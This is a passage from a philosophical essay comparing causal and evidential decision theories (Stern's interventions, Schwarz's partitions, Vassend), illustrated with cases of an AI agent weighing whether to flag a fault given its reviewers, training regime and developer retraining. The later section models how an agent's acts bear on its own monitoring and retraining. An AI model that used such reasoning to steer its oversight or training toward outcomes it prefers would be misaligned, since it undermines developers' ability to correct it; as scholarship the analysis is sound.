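Schwarz credits the point to Stern, whose own example doesn't involve a choice. Stern imagines two meteorologists who have forecast the weather for 31 July. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each. The optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. You know one meteorologist is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6.

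You see rain in New Orleans. Rain was twice as likely on the pessimist's forecast, so your credence that the pessimist is right rises to two thirds. Your credence that the air in Shanghai is bad becomes 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. This seems reasonable, even though you are certain that the weather in New Orleans has no causal connection with the air in Shanghai.

One could reply that the two events must have a hidden connection, perhaps a remote common cause. Stern answers that a common cause would lead you to expect their chances to be correlated, and neither forecast indicates that they are. The example also works if you replace the air in Shanghai with a European team winning the next World Cup. The forecasts could also be a collider, with one cause affecting both the rain and the forecasts and another affecting both the air and the forecasts. Stern sees no reason why information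 about two chances should always reach you through a collider, especially if the forecasts arrive at different times. He concludes that a causal graph constrains which chances an agent should consider possible, but does not directly constrain the agent's credences.

The general reason is that an agent that is unsure of the chances averages them, and averaging does not preserve independence. Suppose X and Y are independent on each of two equally credible hypotheses. The chance of X is x₁ on one and x₂ on the other, and the chance of Y is y₁ or y₂. In the average,

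P(X & Y) − P(X) × P(Y) = ¼ × (x₁ − x₂) × (y₁ − y₂)

For the meteorologists, the right-hand side is ¼ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. Your credence that both cities have bad weather is 0.40, compared with 0.36 if you treated the events as independent. The difference is zero only if the hypotheses assign the same chance to X or the same chance to Y. An agent can therefore be quite uncertain about an outcome without its intervention being correlated with that outcome, as long as its hypotheses all assign the same chance to its intervening.

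### The regime inside and outside the graph

In the training case, agents flag with probability 0.2 under H1 and 0.8 under H2. Suppose that every flag and every silence results from an intervention, and that the agent treats the regimes as two hypotheses about chances, not as a variable in its graph. Both hypotheses have the same graph, in which an intervention causes a flag or silence, which affects the chance of a fix. They differ in the probability of an intervention to flag and the probability of a fix after each act.

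An intervention to flag then raises the agent's credence in H2 to 0.8, and an intervention to stay silent lowers it to 0.2, just as an ordinary flag or silence did. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives the same evidential values as before, 76 and 74. Although the agent has conditioned on interventions, its expected utilities still reflect the evidence its choice gives about its training regime.

If the agent includes the regime as a variable in the graph, do(A) gives 55 for flagging and 65 for silence, as before. An interventionist can fairly say that the regime belongs there, because it is a real feature of the world that influences both the flag and the fix. An event that is four times as likely under H2 as under H1 then no longer counts as an intervention, because it isn't independent of the regime.

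This remedy isn't always available, however. The fact that one meteorologist is right rather than another does not cause rain. You could add a variable for this fact, with arrows to the rain and the air, but those arrows would represent inferences, not causation. Stern points out that adding such non-causal links would not save the Causal Markov Condition as a rule for credences. An agent that was unsure how strongly its learning algorithm responded to corrections might be in a similar position, if the algorithm's responsiveness and the agent's flagging had no common cause.

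### Stern's combined formula

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, deals with uncertain models by combining Lewis's weights with interventions:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(do(A = a) & K)

Stern uses causal models, the K's, in place of Lewis's full hypotheses. An agent that considered two graphs plausible, and two chance distributions for each graph, would have four K's to weigh. In the training case, with the regimes outside the graph, the two K's are H1 and H2, and the formula gives 55 for flagging and 65 for silence, the same values as Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas.

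Schwarz calls this theory "doubly causal". The weights Cr(K) exclude evidence the act provides about which model is true, and do(A) excludes evidence the act provides about common causes within each model. Schwarz doubts that an agent needs to exclude both kinds of evidence.

The probabilities inside each K have to be objective chances. As Stern explains in his dissertation, someone who is 35 per cent confident in a causal graph is 35 per cent confident that the chances in the world have a certain pattern, not that their own credences do. If they became certain of those chances, they should adopt them as their credences.

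If the graph includes a variable for the intervention, each chance distribution contains a chance that the agent will decide to flag. An agent that already had a figure for that chance might seem to have nothing left to decide. Stern considers leaving the intervention out of the graph, but finds this hard to justify because the decision is part of the causal system. He suggests that each K could instead contain a set of chance distributions. The agent could then be confident in K without settling on a particular chance that it will flag.

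The combined formula uses Lewis's weights rather than Jeffrey's, which is a drawback for anyone who hoped to reconcile causal theorists with Jeffrey. In 2017 Stern thought that uncertainty about the chances ruled out deriving causal advice from Jeffrey's formula. He now considers that conclusion "somewhat hasty".

### Constraints on the chances of genuine choices

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern returns to Jeffrey's formula and adds a condition on what counts as a genuine choice. He starts from a simple theorem. Suppose that X and Y are independent in each of several distributions Pᵢ, and that X has the same probability c in all of them. If the agent averages the distributions with weights αᵢ, then in the average

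P(X | Y) = Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) / Σ αᵢ × Pᵢ(Y) = c

The average probability of X is also c, so X and Y remain independent. If every hypothesis gives an intervention the same chance, the intervention can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another. Stern proposes two conditions that would have this effect:

- **Chance Indifference:** a choice is genuine only if all the agent's options have the same chance.
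- **Chance Transparency:** a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain what the chance of each option is.

With two options, Chance Indifference requires each to have a chance of 0.5. Chance Transparency allows any chance, such as 0.3 for flagging, as long as the agent is certain of it. An agent could satisfy Chance Indifference without knowing it, but an agent that regards its choice as satisfying Chance Indifference will also regard it as satisfying Chance Transparency.

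Either condition restores the causal values in the training case. If an intervention to flag is equally likely under both regimes, the agent's credence in H2 stays at 0.5 whichever way it intervenes. Jeffrey's formula then gives 55 for flagging and 65 for silence, with no special weights.

Glymour and Meek assume that no intervention actually occurs. This assumption would also make the chance of an intervention the same in every model, but it would set that chance to zero, where Jeffrey's formula doesn't work.

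Stern defends Chance Indifference as common sense. He suggests that if the chances already inclined you towards one option, the choice wouldn't be fully yours. Chance Transparency draws on a familiar idea in the philosophy of action, that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Perhaps they also know, in the same way, how likely they are to choose each option.

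The agent in the training case satisfies neither condition. Its chance of flagging is 0.2 or 0.8, and it doesn't know which, so Stern's repair does not show that its flag is uninformative about its training. The agent gets 55 and 65 only by setting aside what it knows about how training affects its choices, on the grounds that a choice affected in this way isn't genuine. Developers train agents in order to make some acts more likely than others, so Chance Indifference would exclude most of the decisions a trained agent makes.

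Stern does not insist that either condition is true. He allows that Chance Indifference may be naive and probably false as an account of action, and says that its falsity would start a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach. That argument would have limited force, because Lewis and Skyrms reach the causal values without assuming anything about the chances of choices. It would mainly count against deriving those values from Jeffrey's formula.

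### Refusing to average

If averaging causes the correlation, the agent could decline to average. *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* (Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, 2019) takes this approach so that causal graphs can represent what an agent believes. It describes the agent's credences with a set of probability functions, and counts two variables as independent for the agent if they are independent under every function in the set.

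For the meteorologists, the set would contain two probability functions, one for each forecast. It would not contain mixtures of the two, because a mixture would make rain evidence of bad air. It also would not need to contain a function that combines the pessimist's chance of rain with the optimist's chance of bad air. When you see rain, you update each function separately. The probability of bad air stays at 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, so you learn nothing about Shanghai.

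The drawback is that the agent may have no single ranking of its acts. In the training case, the two functions give these expected utilities:

| | do(flag) | do(silence) |
|---|---|---|
| Function for H1 | 20 | 80 |
| Function for H2 | 90 | 50 |

Silence is better under one function, and flagging is better under the other. A common rule for such sets of functions permits any act that is best under at least one function, so it would permit both here. The reviewer case is easier because, if the agent uses one function for each disposition, silence is better under both.

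But the agent in the training case has a credence of one half in each regime. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu say in a footnote that they haven't decided what to recommend to an agent with credences about the functions in its set. They think it "obviously unreasonable" to ignore those credences, but averaging the set into a single function would break their version of the Causal Markov Condition. They suggest that the agent's state of belief includes both the set and the credences.

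Stern thinks such an agent may average the probability functions in its set. If you are evenly divided between a fair coin and a two-headed one, a credence of 0.75 in heads seems reasonable. He adds that nearly everyone who defends the use of sets of probability functions accepts averaging in such cases. The coin example is persuasive, but the disagreement may matter less for choice than for belief. An agent that kept the set and its credences separate could still calculate the value of do(A) on each function and average those values. This is Stern's combined formula, and it gives 55 and 65.

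It is also difficult to say what independence means for a set of probability functions. *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* argues that there are several definitions, and that none provides a compelling basis for reading an imprecise Bayesian network causally. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu use one of them and acknowledge that others are worth studying.

### Evidence about the outcome of a choice

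An agent that is certain of a single causal model avoids all these difficulties, but its interventions can still be misleading if it has exotic evidence. In Stern's Birthweight Problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked have better prospects, because the other likely cause of low weight is a dangerous genetic condition. The woman must decide whether to start smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant.

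The graph contains the path

I → smoking → weight ← genetic condition

where I is her intervention to smoke or abstain. Before the oracle speaks, I gives her no evidence about the genetic condition, because the path is blocked at the baby's weight, which is a collider. Once she knows that the weight will be low, the path opens. If she intervenes to smoke, smoking may explain the low weight, and the genetic condition becomes less likely. An agent that conditioned on its intervention would count this as a reason to smoke, although smoking can't change the baby's genes.

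Treating the act as an intervention was enough in Muggsy's case because his smoking didn't affect the collider, his height. It isn't enough for the pregnant woman because the intervention affects her baby's weight, which is the collider in her case. The combined formula doesn't help her either, because the correlation arises within a single causal model.

Stern gives another example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight and break down its door if necessary. A crystal ball shows that your front door will be down tomorrow morning, which makes it quite likely that the burglar will choose your house. But if you kick the door down yourself, its condition tomorrow is no longer evidence about the burglar, and the probability that he will choose your house falls back to 1 in 1,000. So conditioning on an intervention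 gives you a strong reason to kick down your own door, even though the kick won't affect the burglar's choice.

Exotic evidence doesn't always correlate an intervention with something it doesn't cause. Suppose that smoking leads to cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that you learn your lungs will blacken whatever you do. If nothing else connects smoking with cancer, an intervention to smoke gives no further evidence of cancer, and Hitchcock's treatment gives the intuitive answer that someone who enjoys smoking may smoke. Stern's variant adds a gene that blackens the lungs and also protects against cancer. An intervention to abstain then makes the gene a more likely explanation of the blackening, so an agent that conditions on its intervention has a misleading reason to abstain.

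### Updating on an intervention

Stern proposes treating the evidence like the act, so that the agent conditions on an intervention that brings the evidence about instead of on the evidence itself. The pregnant woman would suppose that something unrelated to her choice or her baby's genes will make the baby underweight. This cuts the arrows into the baby's weight, so smoking is no longer evidence against the genetic condition, and she has no reason to smoke. Likewise, you would suppose that something other than you or the burglar will knock down your door.

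The method also has ordinary uses. Stern describes someone who knows their lungs are already black and consults a published causal model that includes the future state of the lungs but not their present state. They can enter what they know only through a variable that smoking affects, so ordinary evidence about the present looks like unusual evidence about an effect of smoking.

Something similar could happen in the training case. Suppose the developer has already written a patch that will fix the fault whatever the agent does. The agent's model has no variable for patches, so the agent records only that the fault will be fixed. If it conditions on the fix, its credence in H2 is 0.82 after do(flag) and 0.38 after do(silence). An agent that also hoped to be under H2 would then see flagging as good news. But the patch is unrelated to the regime or the flag, so the agent's credence in H2 should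 stay at 0.5. It does stay there if the agent treats the fix as the result of an intervention.

Unlike the agent with the patch, the pregnant woman has no good reason to think that the evidence came from outside her model. For all she knows, the oracle foresees a low birth weight because she is about to take up smoking. Stern accepts that this is possible. But he argues that a genuine choice must be evidentially autonomous, meaning probabilistically independent of anything the agent takes to be settled, an idea he finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey. While she deliberates, she should therefore ignore the possibilities in which the weight she already knows about depends on her choice.

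In his later paper, Stern uses Chance Indifference to support this requirement. He takes chances to be relative to the agent's evidence, so news that her baby will be underweight raises the chance that she will intervene to smoke. If that chance was 0.5 before the news, it is now higher, and the choice no longer counts as genuine. Chance Transparency does not support the requirement, because she might know the new chance exactly. Stern finds Chance Indifference attractive because it would deal with both uncertain models and exotic evidence.

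However, Stern's solution requires giving up the usual Bayesian rule of conditioning on what you have learned. It tells the woman to condition on something stronger, which she has no reason to believe. Stern himself says that the need to give up this rule may be the start of an argument against causal decision theory. He also concedes that the method can give counterintuitive results, because cutting every arrow into the evidence sometimes discards useful information about background conditions that affect what the act will cause.

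Gallow objects with examples in which the agent is certain that its evidence is exotic, because it knows that the evidence results from the choice it is making. Stern's method seems to make this agent suppose something it knows to be false. Stern answers that such an agent should be certain that it isn't making a genuine choice. On his view, the standards of rational choice then don't apply, so it doesn't matter what the agent does, and the method doesn't have the results Gallow attributes to it.

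This answer is convincing when the evidence leaves nothing to decide. If the oracle says that the baby will be underweight because its mother is going to smoke, she already knows what she will do. But evidence can leave part of a choice open, and then the answer is less convincing. A crystal ball might show that you will break down your own door but not whether you will use your foot or a hammer, and it still seems to matter which would hurt less. Stern could reply that only the choice between foot and hammer is genuine, but he would then need to explain how to separate it from the choice to break the door.

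## Whether the right partition makes do(A) unnecessary

Stern's combined formula weights causal models by the agent's present credences and replaces the act with do(A) within each model. Schwarz argues that the weighting alone is enough. If each model specifies the relevant facts that are already fixed, the agent can condition on the ordinary act within each model. Interventions are then "redundant", and the agent does not have to regard its choice as one.

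### Schwarz's argument

When the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Schwarz treats these possibilities as two causal models with the same graph but different chances. The chance that the predictor expected one box is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so the act can't be evidence about the prediction within either model. Taking both boxes is therefore $1,000 better in each.

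This depends on what the probabilities in a causal model are. Someone who reads them as frequencies could say that the predictor is right about 95 per cent of people, and that this figure stays the same even when one particular box is already full. Schwarz reads them as objective chances at the time of the decision, when the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance. He adds that frequencies also create problems for interventionists, because matching one's credences to frequencies is harder to justify than matching them to chances, and population statistics make it harder to find an independent cause of an act.

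The reviewer case gives different results depending on how much the models settle:

| Causal models used as K's | Chance of an expert in each model | U(flag) | U(silence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 0.9 if forthcoming, 0.1 if reticent | 72 | 18 |
| One model for each assignment | 1 in one model, 0 in the other | 40 | 50 |

If the agent uses a single model, conditioning on its act gives 72 and 18, and it needs do(A) to get the causal values of 40 and 50. If it has a separate model for each assignment, ordinary conditioning already gives the causal values, so do(A) is unnecessary.

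An interventionist might object that neither model represents the case correctly. In each model, the chance of getting a given reviewer is the same whether the agent is forthcoming or reticent, so the arrow from disposition to reviewer has no effect. The correlation now appears only in the agent's credences about the models. If the agent learned that it was going to flag, its credence in the model with an expert would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. Schwarz can accept this, because the developer has already assigned the reviewers, and an agent deciding whether to flag doesn't need a model of how they were assigned.

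### Why the two methods agree

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Let v be a full combination of values that includes the act a, and let pa be the values that v gives to the act's direct causes. The ordinary probability of v can be written as

P(v) = P(pa) × P(a | pa) × P(v | a, pa)

Intervening deletes the factor P(a | pa), so dividing P(v) by it gives the probability of v after the intervention:

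P(v | do(a)) = P(pa) × P(v | a, pa)

Adding up all the combinations in which the outcome is y gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(pa) × P(y | a, pa)

This is back-door adjustment: the agent conditions on the act within each value of some background variables and averages by their prior probabilities. If y covers everything the agent cares about, multiplying by the utilities and adding up gives

EU(do(a)) = Σ P(pa) × V(a & pa)

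The right-hand side is the Lewis–Skyrms formula with the act's direct causes as the K's. In the reviewer case, the only direct cause of the flag is the disposition, so flagging is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 and silence is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50.

Huber derives the same equation from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observations. One rule lets the agent treat intervening on the act as observing it, provided that the background variables block every path between act and outcome that remains after the arrows out of the act are removed. The act's direct causes block these paths because every such path leaves the act through one of them.

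The K's don't have to be direct causes, however. The two methods agree whenever a partition meets three conditions:

- The act does not influence which cell is actual.
- Within each cell, every path between act and outcome is blocked, except those by which the act influences the outcome.
- Positivity holds, so every act has some probability in every cell.

The partition by reviewer meets these conditions, although the reviewer is not a cause of the flag. The only non-causal path from the flag to utility runs back to the disposition and then through the reviewer, so conditioning on the reviewer blocks it. Of the bad partitions in the training case, the one by whether the fault is fixed violates the first condition, and the one with a single cell violates the second.

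A finer partition doesn't always help, even if the act doesn't influence the extra facts. On Muggsy's planet, one gene causes shortness and smoking, and another causes shortness and cancer. Suppose Muggsy doesn't know his height and has each gene independently with probability 0.5. People are short if they have at least one of the genes, and they smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the smoking gene and 0.2 if they don't. The probability that Muggsy has the cancer gene is then 0.5 whether he smokes or not, so a partition with a single cell gives the right answer.

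If Muggsy divides the possibilities by height, smoking wrongly looks protective. Among short people, the probability of the cancer gene is 0.56 given smoking and 0.83 given abstaining, while tall people never have it. Three quarters of people are short, so the averages are 0.42 for smoking and 0.62 for abstaining. Smoking doesn't affect height, but both genes do, so height is a collider and holding it fixed makes the genes correlated. Dividing by the genes as well would remove the error. Lewis's own hypotheses avoid it because they specify how cancer depends on smoking, which height alone doesn't.

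Schwarz's method should block misleading paths because an act's direct causes come before it. A hypothesis that settled every fact already fixed at the time of the act would therefore settle those causes, which always blocks these paths. But the more a hypothesis settles about the act's causes, the closer it comes to settling the act, which puts positivity at risk.

Schwarz's method also needs as much causal knowledge as do(A), because the agent can't check the conditions on the partition without knowing which arrows exist. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, observes that theories of causation and theories of rational decision both remove spurious correlations by conditioning on a carefully chosen partition. He says the name "causal decision theory" reflects the view that causation is the prior notion. Schwarz's argument is compatible with that view,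 because it removes interventions from decision theory but keeps causation.

A well-chosen partition can also handle some exotic evidence. In Stern's Birthweight Problem, the pregnant woman could use two cells, one in which her baby has the genetic condition and one in which it doesn't, and weight them by her credences after the oracle tells her the baby will be underweight. Within each cell, smoking is no evidence about the condition, so she has no reason to smoke. This works only if a baby can be underweight without either smoking or the condition. If those were the only causes, abstaining would be inconsistent with the oracle's news in the cell without the condition, so its value there would be undefined.

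### When a cell rules out an act

The same problem arises without oracles if the agent's disposition determines its act. Suppose again that forthcoming agents always flag and reticent agents never do, and that the developer's tests still lead to the wrong kind of reviewer one time in ten.

| | Partition by disposition | Partition by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 if forthcoming, undefined if reticent | 90 with an expert, −10 without |
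| Silence | Undefined if forthcoming, 10 if reticent | 100 with an expert, 0 without |
| U(flag) and U(silence) | Undefined | 40 and 50 |

The agent can't leave out an undefined value because, as Gallow notes, one undefined term makes the whole sum undefined. The partition by reviewer still works because the tests are fallible, so 5 per cent of agents flag without having an expert and 5 per cent stay silent despite having one. Schwarz has a clear advantage over Glymour and Meek here, because ordinary conditioning gives the causal values even though this version of the case contains no intervention event to condition on.

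Lewis would not accept the two dispositions as K's, because he requires each K to be compatible with every available act. Gallow argues that Skyrms is committed to the same requirement. If a factor is outside the agent's influence, it would stay the same whichever act the agent performed. So if the agent is able to flag, it must be possible for the agent to flag while the factor stays the same. A factor that excludes flagging therefore can't be outside the influence of an agent who is able to flag.

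A disposition formed long ago can be outside the agent's influence even if the combination of that disposition and the law that dispositions determine acts is not. It is the combination that excludes the act. Gallow shows that facts can be outside an agent's influence separately but not jointly, using an example from quantum physics. An agent can prepare a pair of photons in either of two ways before they reach a filter. Each photon has a 50 per cent chance of getting through whichever way the agent chooses, but the chance that both get through is 41 per cent with one preparation and 9 per cent with the other. So an agent can't assume that facts which are each beyond its influence together make an acceptable K.

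Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, draws the more drastic conclusion that an agent that is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate. On Pruss's interpretation, causal decision theory ranks your options by how good the news of each would be to an imagined person, Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism is true, Fred already knows what you will do, so the value of one of your two options is undefined.

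This conclusion follows only if the K's have to include everything upstream. The partition by reviewer can leave out the disposition, because the disposition makes no further difference to utility once the reviewer and the act are fixed. Pruss's argument is therefore a good reason not to put every settled fact into K, and Schwarz doesn't need to. In Newcomb's problem, his models only have to specify what is in the box.

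Leaving the disposition out of the partition no longer helps if disposition also determines the reviewer. Suppose forthcoming agents always flag and always have an expert, and reticent agents never flag and never have one. The deterministic program whose developer first ran a copy of it is in a similar position. Since no agent flags without an expert or stays silent with one, the partition by reviewer also has undefined values. Ordinary conditioning can't give the causal values on any other partition either, because a cell with only one kind of agent excludes one of the acts, and in a cell with both kinds, flagging is still conclusive evidence of an expert.

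### What supplies the missing values

In the reviewer case, the agent can take the missing values from its utilities, because the reviewer and the act together determine everything it cares about. A flag without an expert is worth −10 and silence with an expert is worth 100, even if the agent is certain that neither ever happens. With those values filled in, the partition by reviewer again gives 40 and 50.

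The training case is harder. If training under H1 made flagging impossible, the missing value would depend on how likely a fix would be after a flag, and the agent's utilities don't determine that probability.

Counting undefined values as zero would be a poor solution. In the version of the reviewer case with a perfect assignment, it would make flagging worth 45 and silence worth 0. Gallow adopts a convention of this kind in an appendix to shorten his proofs, but his theorems exclude the cases where it matters.

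Lewis's solution was that a rational agent never gives these combinations zero credence. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its reviewer doesn't match its act, all four values are defined, and the partition by reviewer gives 40 and 50. But in the training case, a tiny credence that agents under H1 flag is not enough. If such flags came only from malfunctions that also disrupted training, conditioning on them would show how malfunctioning agents fare. Records would not help much either, because if agents under H1 flagged with probability 0.002, 500 of them would produce one flag on average.

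Structural equations provide the missing values more directly. With a perfect assignment, one equation makes the flag depend on the disposition, another does the same for the reviewer, and a third gives the utility of each combination of flag and reviewer. Setting the flag replaces only the flag's equation. If the agent is reticent, the remaining equations then imply that the reviewer is not an expert and that the utility is −10, although the original equations never produce that combination of flag and reviewer. This is why Pearl doesn't need positivity. Huber notes that the problem is more pressing for someone who has only a graph and a probability distribution.

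When positivity fails, the agent needs more than conditional probability, but causal theorists can supply it without do(A). One of Lewis's hypotheses might be that if the agent flagged, the chance of an expert would be 0. That chance can be definite even if the agent has credence 0 that it will flag under that hypothesis, so the agent can use it in place of the undefined conditional credence. Imaging instead moves the agent's credence of 0.5 in silence without an expert to flagging without an expert. Both methods give 40 and 50, the same values as do(A).

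Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, argues that these methods are forms of conditioning. He starts from a prior that gives positive probability to every possible world, including worlds that violate the equations. The agent then conditions on the proposition that things are as they would be if the act had been set. Huber claims that this gives the same probabilities as do(A).

The claim needs a further assumption about the prior. Suppose that, with a perfect assignment, the prior gives 0.49 to each of the two worlds that obey the equations and 0.01 to the world where a reticent agent flags without an expert. Huber's proposition for flagging is true in that last world and in the ordinary world where a forthcoming agent flags and has an expert. Conditioning on it makes the probability of an expert 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98, whereas do(flag) makes it 0.5. To get 0.5 by conditioning,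 the prior would have to make these two flagging worlds equally probable. But an agent that trusts the equations thinks that reticent agents hardly ever flag, so Huber's method would require it to use credences it doesn't have.

### Counterfactuals without interventions

Computer scientists usually analyse causal reasoning with interventions, but recent work suggests they could use counterfactuals instead. In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent each state of the world by the facts that are true in it and a "causal base", a set of rules that all hold in it. One state is at least as similar to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and changes no fact that the other leaves unchanged. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the most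 similar states where its antecedent holds.

Lewis described "small miracles", slight breaches of law that allow a different act after the same past. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues replace this vague idea with a minimal change to the causal base. They prove that a standard interventionist definition of actual cause, which identifies the events that caused a particular outcome, is equivalent to one in their language that doesn't use interventions.

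Their theory doesn't deal with choice and has no probabilities or utilities, but it applies to the version of the reviewer case with a perfect assignment. That version has two rules: an agent flags if and only if it is forthcoming, and it has an expert if and only if it is forthcoming. Suppose a reticent agent stays silent. In one of the most similar states where it flags, it is still reticent and has no expert, but the rule about flagging has changed. In another, it is forthcoming and has an expert, and both rules still hold. The first state changes fewer facts and the second keeps more rules, so neither is closer. The theory therefore doesn't make it true that the agent would have no expert if it flagged.

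The paper's example of a video game in which pressing a certain key makes a character jump is similar. If the player pressed the key, the character might jump. It would jump if the player pressed the key and the rule connecting the key to jumping still held. Likewise, the causal reading of the reviewer case requires adding that the disposition and the rule about reviewers stay the same. Then only the rule about flagging can be broken, and that is the equation that do(flag) replaces. So the theory doesn't need interventions as a basic notion, but the agent still has to specify which rule its act would break.

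### An option that leaves things alone

Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that conditioning on common causes can't always reproduce causal reasoning. His example is a computer that mostly works but sometimes freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. The owner should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how it behaves, while an attempted repair will probably make it worse. Vassend thinks people often reason this way when they lack the precise probabilities needed to calculate expected utilities.

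He represents the situation with a hidden condition, a setting that normally adapts to the condition, and an outcome that is good when the two match. The condition influences both the setting and the outcome, and the setting influences the outcome. You can force the setting to either of its two values or do something irrelevant, such as going to see a film. Suppose the two hidden conditions are equally likely and, if you leave the system alone, the setting matches the condition 90 per cent of the time. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.9, but it falls to 0.5 if you force the setting, because that cuts the setting's link with the condition.

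Vassend makes two claims about such cases:

- Supposing that you leave the system alone doesn't change your credence in a good outcome.
- Supposing that you interfere, in either way, lowers it.

He argues that an evidential theorist can't accept both. Your overall credence in a good outcome is an average of your credences conditional on each act, weighted by how likely you are to perform that act. If one act leaves your credence unchanged and the others lower it, the average must be lower than your overall credence, which is a contradiction. Conditioning on common causes doesn't help, because the acts and the outcome have no common cause here.

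Vassend's proof has a gap. He doesn't want to assume that agents have credences about their own acts, so he requires only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts would fit their other credences. An assignment that gives leaving the system alone a probability of 1 always fits, and both claims are then true together. The proof fails in this case because it multiplies each inequality by the probability of an act, and every act of interfering has probability zero. It therefore needs a weak positivity assumption, that the agent has not entirely ruled out interfering. Most people who are still deliberating meet this condition, so the repaired argument covers ordinary cases.

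Even then, the evidential view recommends the right act. If you think the three acts are equally likely, your overall credence in a good outcome is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.63. Leaving the system alone raises it to 0.9, and interfering lowers it to 0.5. An evidential theorist can therefore reject Vassend's claim about leaving the system alone and still advise you to leave it alone.

Vassend replies that, on the evidential view, your prior credence about a system has to allow for your own possible acts. If your computer malfunctions about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a probability of two thirds of getting through next week, without first asking how likely you are to tamper with it. The interventionist can keep one distribution for the system by itself and derive another for each intervention. Vassend accepts that an evidential theorist could copy these results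 by choosing suitable conditional probabilities, but he sees no evidential reason for keeping two distributions. He also thinks that if the evidential theorist may use any causal reasoning to choose those probabilities, the two theories hardly differ.

This doesn't give Lewis and Skyrms a reason to adopt do(A). If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the two hidden conditions are the K's, their formula gives 0.9 for leaving the system alone and 0.5 for each way of interfering. The averaging argument applies to them as well, because your choice is independent of the hidden condition here and all the theories assign the same probabilities. The interventionist avoids the contradiction by starting from a distribution that leaves you out, and Lewis and Skyrms can do the same. Vassend's complaint about evidential reasons doesn't apply to them, because they already rely on causal knowledge.

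Vassend thinks the example particularly favours the interventionist version of causal decision theory, although he notes that most philosophers consider the versions equivalent and that Pearl is less sure. He does identify a real oversight among interventionists, many of whom treat every decision as an intervention. Leaving the system alone doesn't assign the setting a value, so it isn't do(X = x) for any x. The interventionist has to add either an empty intervention, which changes nothing, or a separate variable for the agent's act. The partition formula needs the separate variable too, because an agent that conditioned on values of the setting would compare only the two ways of interfering, each worth 0.5, and overlook leaving the system alone, which is worth 0.9.

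## Agents whose acts affect their own monitoring and training

An agent's flag can be linked to the agent's monitoring or training in four ways, and the flag causes a change in only one of them. The table lists what each dependency hypothesis K must specify for partition value to include what the flag causes and exclude what it merely indicates.

| Link | Does the act cause it? | What K must settle |
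|---|---|---|
| The developer responds to the act | Yes | How the developer would respond to each act |
| Earlier tests picked up the disposition behind the act | No | The disposition, or whatever the tests led to |
| The training regime shaped the disposition | No | The regime |
| Copies of the agent act alike | No | What the copies do |

In the reviewer case, the only link is through earlier tests. The training case includes both a response to the flag and a regime that shaped the agent, so K must specify the regime and leave open whether the fault gets fixed.

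The next case, unlike the previous two, involves copies of the agent. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and retrains it only if more than half of them flag. One copy's flag will almost never make the difference, but it is strong evidence that the others are flagging too. An evidential agent would therefore treat its own flag as evidence that retraining is coming. An agent that holds fixed what the other copies do would count only the small chance that its flag is decisive.

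### Monitoring before and after the act

"Monitoring" can refer both to what a developer set up before the act and to what the developer does in response to it. An agent that uses one variable for both will get the wrong answer whether or not it holds that variable fixed.

Suppose we change the reviewer case so that if an agent without an expert reviewer raises a flag, the developer assigns it an expert 30 per cent of the time. The agent should hold fixed the reviewer it had when it chose and let the final reviewer depend on the flag. A flag is still worth 90 if the agent already has an expert. Otherwise, it is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × (−10) = 20.

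| What the agent holds fixed | Flag | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer it had when it chose | 55 | 50 |
| The reviewer it ends up with | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| Nothing | 77.4 | 18 |

Flagging is now better by 5 points, because it raises the probability of an expert reviewer by 0.15, which adds 15 points, and itself subtracts 10. An agent that holds the final reviewer fixed ignores this effect and does not flag. An agent that holds nothing fixed does flag, but most of the 59-point advantage it calculates comes from treating flagging as evidence about the original assignment.

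Timing is only a rough guide to what belongs in K. If the developer decided last week to audit the agent tomorrow, the audit comes after the act but doesn't depend on it, so K can include it. A policy of upgrading the reviewer after a flag also belongs in K, but the upgrade itself doesn't.

### The decision rule as a variable

Besides conditioning on the act or setting it, MacDermott and colleagues add a third possibility by putting the agent's decision rule into the graph. In their mechanised causal graphs, each ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism, which fixes the variable's probabilities given its ordinary direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the decision rule, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow from this rule to the prediction's mechanism explains why the choice and the prediction match, so a separate disposition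 is no longer needed in the graph.

With A for the act, R for the rule and O for the agent's observations, the three ways of computing expected utility are:

- **Condition on the act:** E(U | A = a, O = o)
- **Set the act:** E(U | do(A = a), O = o)
- **Set the rule:** E(U | do(R = r))

To apply them to the two cases, suppose every agent follows one of two rules, "always flag" or "never flag". In the reviewer case, half the agents follow each rule, and the developer's tests identify an agent's rule correctly 90 per cent of the time. In the training case, 20 per cent of agents under H1 and 80 per cent under H2 follow "always flag".

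| | Reviewer case: flag | Reviewer case: silence | Training case: flag | Training case: silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
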